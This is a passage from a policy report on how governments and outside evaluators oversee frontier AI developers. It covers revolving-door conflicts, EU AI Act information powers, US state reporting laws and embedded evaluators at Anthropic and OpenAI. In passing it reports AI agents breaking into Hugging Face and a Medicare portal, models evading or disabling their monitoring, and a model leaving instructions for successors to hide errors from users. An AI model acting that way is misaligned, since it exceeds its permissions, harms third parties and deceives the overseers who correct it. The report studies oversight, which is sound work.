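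The documented British cases involve other organisations and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed UK AISI until the government abolished the department in 2026. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes staff who came from the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy; the Ellison Institute of Technology; and Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and advice.

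TBI paid for Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to work in the department for 11 months from November 2024. According to his LinkedIn page, he advised on carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. Faculty sent a mid-level employee for four months in October 2024. The government would not tell openDemocracy what that person did.

The article's headline refers to Gilbert, a senior official who had led a technical AI team in government. She left, then returned to the department for four months on secondment. She told openDemocracy that the Ellison Institute had seconded her to hand over to her interim replacement. She then became head of AI at TBI. openDemocracy suggests that this kind of secondment could be a loophole in the rules that stop former civil servants from lobbying old colleagues. A handover is a fairly innocent reason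 to return, but the rules would also need to cover people who return for worse reasons.

During the 2024 election campaign, Faculty had also lent an employee to Peter Kyle, who later became the minister in charge of DSIT. The employee worked one day a week for two months, which the Labour Party valued at £36,000, or about £600 an hour by openDemocracy's calculation. Faculty later won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from departments other than DSIT. openDemocracy reports no evidence that the secondments were connected to these contracts.

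The government said it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and that its usual ethics rules covered every secondee. As far as anyone has reported, none of the secondees tested frontier models. Their work is more relevant to how the government promotes AI than to how it checks models, although one department did both.

von Knebel points out that borrowed expertise can leave a government more dependent than before if its own staff learn nothing from it. A secondee who runs a test alone for six months takes the skill away again. One who trains two permanent colleagues leaves something behind, and the government then has less need to ask for another secondee.

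### Developers in the US Tech Force

Several developers take part in the US Tech Force, part of which resembles secondment. The scheme mainly hires early-career engineers directly into government, but it also takes managers from partner companies. The first partners OPM named included OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. Scale AI, which wrote a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, was among those that joined later. According to OPM, partners help with training, nominate employees for temporary service and help create routes into private-sector jobs for people who finish the program.

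Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that the government is recruiting more than 100 managers from these companies, including OpenAI and xAI. The managers take unpaid leave and the government pays their salaries, but they formally remain company employees and their shares continue to vest, meaning that they still come to own stock the company has promised them. Someone whose shares vest evenly over three years would receive a third of them during a one-year posting.

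A criminal statute bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (March 2026) concluded that the law generally allows a company's shares to keep vesting while an employee is on leave to work in government, because the shares reward earlier work for the company. The department considered factors including how closely the company deals with the agency, whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf, and whether the company would let the shares vest during other kinds of leave.

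The conclusion rests on assumptions that OPM supplied. OPM asked the department to assume that the company is large, publicly traded and has many kinds of customers, and that the employee works on individual technology projects and does not make policy. The department was also to assume that recruits would recuse themselves from, or stay out of, anything affecting their own company. It expressly did not address stock in start-ups.

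A posting at CAISI would fit those assumptions badly. CAISI is small and deals constantly with a few developers, and OpenAI was still privately held when the department gave its opinion. An OpenAI employee could not test OpenAI's models, and might have to avoid its rivals' models too, since a damaging report on a Google model could help OpenAI. If so, recusal would leave that person with very little to do. The scheme is mainly meant to modernise the government's own technology, and there is no sign that CAISI has taken anyone through it.

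In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argues that nearly everyone the government would want from the private sector has stock of this kind, so making them forfeit it would be unworkable. The size of the awards at AI companies supports his argument. But Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that he would have refused to let somebody with AI stock advise the government on AI.

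An official quoted by Friedman (2026) expects many Tech Force recruits to want private-sector jobs afterwards, and says the government has lined up partner companies for them. This could attract more applicants, and could also lead even early-career engineers who own no stock to start their government jobs with a particular future employer in mind.

### Advisers who keep their business interests

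Ian Hogarth accepted much stricter terms than the Tech Force offers when he became the first chair of what is now UK AISI in June 2023. He was a technology investor and remained a partner at the venture capital firm Plural. A part-time chair who is also an investor can bring contacts and commercial judgement that a career official may lack, but may also hold investments that official decisions could make more valuable.

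DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI as directly within the scope of the institute's work. Hogarth gave up his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also gave up a stake in Faculty, though officials had not required it.

The agreement set the sale price of each stake at its value on the date Hogarth became chair. He would not gain from any later rise in value, so he had no financial reason to delay the sale or to help the company in the meantime.

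He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He promised not to pass on confidential information, which is the hardest of these commitments to check because a chair who learns which safeguards are failing could use that knowledge when judging almost any AI start-up, without repeating it to anyone.

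Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, had stakes in almost 500 technology companies while advising the Prime Minister, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. His public register had left out several AI businesses, and DSIT at first refused to publish the full list, which Democracy for Sale obtained through a freedom of information request. With that many holdings, it is difficult even to work out which decisions create a conflict.

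An adviser can also have competing duties within government. Henry de Zoete, who became UK AISI's director in August 2026, had earlier taken a part-time post as the government's adviser on AI and investment. According to Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, his job was to help attract investment and support British technology companies. That experience gives him useful contacts at developers. But the government might be less keen on a damaging report about a company whose investment it wants. Anthropic, for example, signed a $45 billion computing deal with the British company Nscale the month he became director.

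### Officials who join companies

Clifford later became Britain's most prominent example of an official joining a developer. He had helped to build the taskforce that became UK AISI, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

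Officials had known since 31 July. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Parliament in a letter that they had assessed the conflict and agreed measures in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would prevent its information from being used to the company's advantage. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned two days later.

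The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA has a commercial licence with Anthropic, so Clifford would have chaired a customer of his employer. Anthropic said he had no part in, or sight of, its dealings with ARIA. Nobody has alleged that he acted improperly.

Ministers asked him to stay until 6 November while they looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Officials seem to have relied too readily on recusal. Much of what ARIA funds involves AI, so a chair who avoided every decision that mattered to Anthropic might have missed a large part of the job.

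Rishi Sunak, who announced the institute's creation as prime minister, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, found no reason to think the job was a reward for anything he had done in office. It barred him from lobbying the British government for the company and limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics.

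Most of those conditions lasted two years from the day he left office. He applied 14 months after leaving, so these conditions covered only about the first ten months of the job. After that, he still could not use privileged information, but the limits on lobbying and on his role had expired.

The rules for officials are similar. DSIT's head of AI incubation left on 31 March 2026 and joined TBI as an engineer 13 days later (DSIT, 2026). The department banned him from lobbying for TBI for a year, but allowed him to contact the government about TBI's work on "matters aligned with government policy". That is a generous exception for a think tank whose business is influencing policy. An official who left the digital identity programme for another employer that month got a two-year ban.

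These conditions apply only after officials leave, so they do little to deter them from going easy on a company in the hope of a job offer.

### Evidence from other regulators

Economists have two main theories of how the prospect of a company job affects a regulator. It may make the regulator more lenient toward possible employers. Or it may make the regulator work harder, because companies want to hire people who know the rules well and have been difficult opponents. Studies of financial regulators mostly support the second theory, while the best-known study of patent examiners supports the first.

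In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator, the SEC, and their work on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough the lawyers were by the damages recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. The study also found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

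Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), used the published CVs of American banking regulators to trace their moves in and out of the private sector. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This is hard to explain if banks hire regulators as a reward for leniency, but easier if strict enforcement makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable. Regulators whose knowledge is valuable may also have a reason to prefer complicated rules. The study tracks staff movements across whole states, so it cannot show whether a particular regulator did a particular bank a favour.

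*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines individual decisions by US patent examiners, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. Much of this leniency extended to other potential employers, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Other inventors later cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let through weaker applications.

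von Knebel summarises research that points both ways. Some studies find that industry prefers to hire regulators who were tougher than average. Others find that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of the industry in their last year in office. For a tester on a two-year tour of duty, the last year is half of the job.

One likely reason the results differ is that an SEC lawyer's work is more visible than a patent examiner's. An SEC lawyer faces an opponent in a public case, so the opposing law firm can see how good the lawyer is. A patent examiner who approves a weak application pleases the applicant, and usually nobody else is there to object.

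AI testing involves both kinds of work. A red-team member who breaks through a developer's safeguards gives the developer a good reason to hire them, so hoping for a job there should make red teams try harder. Deciding how strongly to word a report, or whether a low score is reassuring, is closer to examining a patent. A slightly more lenient judgement would please the developer, and few people would see the harsher one that could have been made.

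The small number of developers makes the patent result more worrying. A patent examiner handles applications from many firms, most of which will never offer the examiner a job. CAISI has agreements with five developers, so almost every closed model its staff test comes from a possible employer. A tester who angers one of the five also loses a much larger share of future job options than an examiner who angers one law firm.

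However, staff at UK AISI and CAISI have less to offer a company in return for a job, because neither body has powers over developers. Favours from the EU AI Office's staff would be worth more. A study like these is unlikely to settle the question soon, because the testing bodies employ too few people and publish too few of their decisions.

### Which safeguards work

Divestment is the most reliable safeguard against a financial conflict of interest, because once someone has sold their shares, nobody needs to keep checking how they use their position. Its weakness is the cost to the seller, as Hogarth found. It has also been awkward for employees of private companies, who cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic's listing should make this easier for its former staff.

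Recusal is less burdensome and works well when conflicts are rare, but in this field they are not. Onwurah asked ministers whether a conflict could ever be too significant to manage through recusal. There is a good case that it could be when the person leads the organisation or when most of the organisation's work affects their company. Recusal is much more practical for a junior tester with one former employer.

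A testing body could adopt a standing rule that nobody tests a former employer's models. But if two members of a five-person red team came from OpenAI, the team would have to test every OpenAI model without the two people who know the company best. A better rule would let them explain to their colleagues how OpenAI works, while others run the tests and sign the report. The ban could also end after a few years, once the person no longer holds shares in the company or has close working relationships there.

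Cooling-off periods restrict what people do after they leave. A ban on lobbying is little burden to technical testers, but it also does little to stop them moving to developers, who have more use for them as engineers than as lobbyists. A ban on joining a developer would deal with the problem more directly, but it would put off recruits, as von Knebel warns, unless the government paid them while they waited. Six months' pay at UK AISI's £145,000 ceiling is £72,500. If 25 people left each year and all qualified, this would cost about £1.8 million, or less than 3% of the institute's annual budget.

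Even a six-month wait would protect some secrets, because models improve so quickly that what a tester knows about a rival's unreleased model soon loses much of its value. Knowledge of the institute's private test questions stays useful longer, so the institute would have to replace some of them when staff leave for a developer.

Disclosing conflicts of interest lets people judge whether the other safeguards are adequate, though it does not remove the conflicts. The British government published Hogarth's interests in some detail, while Clifford's full list came out only after a freedom of information request. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI seems to publish anything similar for the technical staff who run the tests. They could do so without naming anyone, by stating in each report how many testers had worked for the developer, how recently, and whether any still owned its shares.

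## Legal powers to demand information

A law can oblige developers to share information with testers by penalising those that refuse. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep testers honest, but they do not create this obligation. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to penalise frontier model developers that refuse to share information. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain facts without being asked.

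### How the EU's powers work

The AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market and sets extra duties for models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Most frontier models probably fall into this group. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

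*Article 91*, in the European Commission's official text, lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. Under Article 92, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, it must first consult a board of national representatives. It can skip the questions when investigating a systemic risk to the EU. Its own staff or outside experts can do the testing, and the developer must give them access.

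The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the systems that host it, including more access than the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot spoil a long test by capping the testers' usage. It can also make the developer switch off logging, because logs might reveal the testers' questions. UK AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for terms like these.

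Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's official text, the Commission can then ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An office that cannot carry out a convincing evaluation therefore cannot use this second power. The article's more general power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains most of the safety duties. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, or make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

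Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the same maximum applies to breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information and refusing access to a model, which means a developer cannot count on a smaller fine by hiding a problem.

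Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, if the Commission has initial evidence of an infringement, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings.

### The first months of enforcement

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill, much like UK AISI. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had met with the Commission four or five times about Mythos without agreeing to give it access.

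The Commission used the first of its new powers within a month of gaining them on 2 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler says that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, while Mondaq says 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler represents developers and 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

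Article 91, which covers models, requires the developer to "supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Mätzler reports that the office nonetheless titled its letters "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional. Mondaq explains that companies may ignore a "simple" request when it concerns certain AI systems rather than models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests from the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the summer's break-ins by the companies' agents. Both companies had already given the office some documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient. This is the clearest example so far of the new powers making a difference, because the office could then demand more.

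Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies, including some from Chinese companies, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. The Commission does not appear to have ordered access to a closed model or fined a developer under these rules.

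This slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where talks fail. Talks may well produce fuller answers when both sides know a formal demand could follow. But developers can use them to delay. Before August, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission urging it to use its powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

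Political pressure could also hold the Commission back. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A developer might also have to break American law to give European testers access if the US government again barred the release of models to foreign nationals, as it did with Anthropic in June.

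### Reporting duties in California and New York

A power to demand information works best when the regulator knows what to ask for. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, address this by requiring developers to report certain things without being asked. The table draws on the comparison in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper that predates the final text of New York's law.

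| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summarise the risks of internal use | Every quarter, in confidence | Every quarter, in confidence |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, reviewed every year | Yes, reviewed every year |
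| Protect certain staff who report concerns | Yes | No |

The registration, framework and quarterly duties apply to large frontier developers. Incident reports and quarterly summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. Officials in both states may pass reports on to other parts of government.

The quarterly summaries give state officials information that UK AISI and CAISI have no right to. But the developer writes each summary, and neither law requires it to include the underlying test results or gives officials a way to check the summary, such as a compulsory private audit. A developer could probably understate a risk without telling an outright lie.

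Models can also change a lot in a quarter. If frontier models' hacking abilities double every four months, as UK AISI estimated, they grow to about 1.7 times their previous level between one summary and the next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day through February. By March it may be far more capable. But each developer sets its own criteria for which changes require a new disclosure, so the company could decide that no single day's change was large enough.

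### Models that never leave the company

Companies have strong reasons to use their most capable models internally, particularly to speed up their research. They may run these models with fewer safeguards and give them access to company code and computers. Users, journalists and outside researchers cannot see these models, so a regulator gets none of the warnings that usually follow a public release.

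Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the model. A company could therefore treat a model as an experiment for months while its engineers used it every day.

The EU's position is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exception for some purely internal uses does not apply to systemic-risk models.

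This came into dispute after the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute its scope. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her case is strong for a model that the company already sells or uses in its daily work, but much weaker for a prototype that has only run in tests, even though a prototype with its safeguards removed may be more dangerous.

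Even where a law covers internal models, a regulator may be unable to show that it applies. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a regulator suspects that a company has secretly trained one. The regulator must show that the law covers the company before demanding its computing records, but those records contain the evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies this problem in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. Its ban on deploying models that break the rules would apply only to models released outside the company.

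The European Commission may need information from a company to prove that it is entitled to request that information. This problem matters most for a company that has never released a model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe, so the Commission can ask them questions without first proving that they are AI developers. It may still struggle to show that it is entitled to information about a particular unreleased model, or to find out that the model exists.

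New York's registration duty helps by making large developers identify themselves, but it does not require them to list their internal models. The EU comes closer to solving the problem by requiring developers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Both rules rely on the company to come forward. A better starting point would be something a regulator can see from outside, such as a company's revenue or purchases of computing power. The law could then require any company above a certain size to declare its largest models, including any it has not released.

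Employees can also help regulators learn what to ask for. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report violations. The Associated Press reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. One tip that a model exists could be enough for the AI Office to write a precise request about it.

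### What a reporting duty would have changed

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much depends on when the developer notices a problem and whom it has to tell. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. These dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

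On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission did not yet have enforcement powers.

The delay was much longer in the Medicare case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September.

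The next table applies the two states' deadlines to both incidents. The Medicare deadlines are based on the assumption that OpenAI noticed the access on the day it happened. If OpenAI noticed later, those deadlines would be later by the same amount.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Deadline at 72 hours | 23 July | 21 June |
| Deadline at 15 days | 4 August | 3 July |
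| When a government knew | By 31 July (European Commission) | 10 September (Australia) |

A reporting duty would have made little difference to how soon the Commission learned about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told it before a 15-day deadline would have expired, although a 72-hour deadline might have saved some days. The longer delay was the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. A reporting deadline cannot shorten that delay, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Requiring developers to monitor their agents would help more, and the AI Office's August requests covered monitoring among other subjects.

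In the Medicare case, a deadline could have saved more than two months, but only if OpenAI had noticed early and been required to tell the Australian government. If OpenAI had reported to California, SB 53 would have allowed state officials to share the report with other state agencies and the US federal government, but Australia might still have heard nothing. A duty to warn the organisation whose systems a model has entered would have been more useful to Australia than a faster report to a regulator elsewhere.

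It is also doubtful whether either state law would have applied. RAISE takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). SB 53 was already in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, and neither incident appears to have injured anyone. A separate part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI might have had to report under that part, but it also has conditions a company could dispute, and a reporting deadline has little effect if the developer can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

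### Powers without enough staff

The AI Office has strong powers, but its safety team has only 38 people, who must now review the answers the office has requested. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the size of the present safety team.

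Article 91 requires the Commission to specify what information it wants, so having too few skilled staff would weaken its requests. If the Commission asked only for "information on testing", a company could send a thousand pages that leave out the important failures. Skilled staff could ask for every attempt at a particular evaluation, including abandoned runs.

Staff shortages also weaken the threat of a fine. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for a misleading answer. If the AI Office would catch such an answer only one time in 20, the expected fine is at most €15 million. If better staff raised that to one time in four, the expected fine could reach €75 million, which would give the developer a stronger reason to be honest without any change in the law.

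Legal powers to demand information are useful even to a small regulator. The developer has to collect the documents, and it can be fined for a false statement in a formal reply even if the truth emerges only years later through a leak or an accident. A developer that has to answer questions about its monitoring may also find and fix gaps before it replies. The regulator needs much less technical skill to get these benefits than to evaluate a model.

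The Commission is trying to make up for its small staff with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began. The panel can warn the Commission about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, under the rules in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without an open call for experts. It has also made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, its lead scientific adviser.

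Sixty experts are a substantial addition to a team of 38, but they advise the office rather than do its daily work. They are probably most useful for framing questions and spotting implausible answers. A long evaluation needs people who can work on it full-time in a secure place. The Commission says it is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), though it has given few details.

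The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part of the contract for evaluating AI agents. Contractors can supply skills much faster than the Commission can hire under EU rules, but many of the best-qualified firms may also work for developers. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, though the regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have them. Reading this requirement strictly would rule out much of the available expertise, while reading it leniently could leave the Commission relying on testers who need the developers' business.

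## Private evaluators working inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered to make up for the small number of government testers by letting private testers work inside the companies, see much of what the companies' own safety staff see, and publish what they find. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to taking in these "embedded evaluators". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". By the end of November both companies had made agreements with outside organisations, but on quite different terms.

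### What an embedded evaluator does

Outside evaluators have mostly worked remotely. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it remote access to the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. These were fairly good terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable.

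Embedded evaluators work in the company's offices and on its systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who run them, argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing only the final version of a model misses problems that arise earlier. The paper adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. A model that occasionally tries to disable its monitoring is much less dangerous if the monitoring covers every copy of the model and somebody reads the alerts. A tester who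 can only send the model questions cannot check either condition.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, shows why evaluators need enough time inside a company. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data. Without the extra days and the skill to notice those gaps, they would have written their report from incomplete evidence.

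### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, at least with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

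Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as METR does not reveal the redacted content. These terms are considerably better than those METR accepted from OpenAI four months earlier.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

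Anthropic chose Accenture, the consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, which earlier lent staff to the British government, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That averages $200 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than twice UK AISI's annual budget and about 13 times what CAISI has for 2026. The money may pay for more than evaluations of Anthropic's models, but it suggests that private testing could soon be much larger than public testing.

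Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet this standard. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also helps customers adopt Claude and would lose business if it reported that Claude was unsafe. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

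Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company has said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Each organisation has a specific task, and none has the general access that METR has at Anthropic.

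Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the model's reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users.

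Apollo will get code, data, training results and saved copies of models, but only for the claims, models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold material that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or is valuable intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

METR will study how models behave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will analyse models during training. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to oversight because its main audience is OpenAI's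 researchers.

The table compares the agreements.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Money and resources | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR takes no fee | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risk assessment | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, safeguards and alignment | Anthropic pays | More limited rights than METR's; details unsettled in September |
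| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine controls | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee is unclear | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Unclear | Mainly internal, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, and possibly monitoring | METR takes no fee | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
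| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Unclear | OpenAI redacts confidential information |

These arrangements are all voluntary, so either side can presumably end them or decline to renew them. Apollo's runs out after four months, and OpenAI will have read Apollo's reports by the time it decides whether to continue.

### Talking to employees

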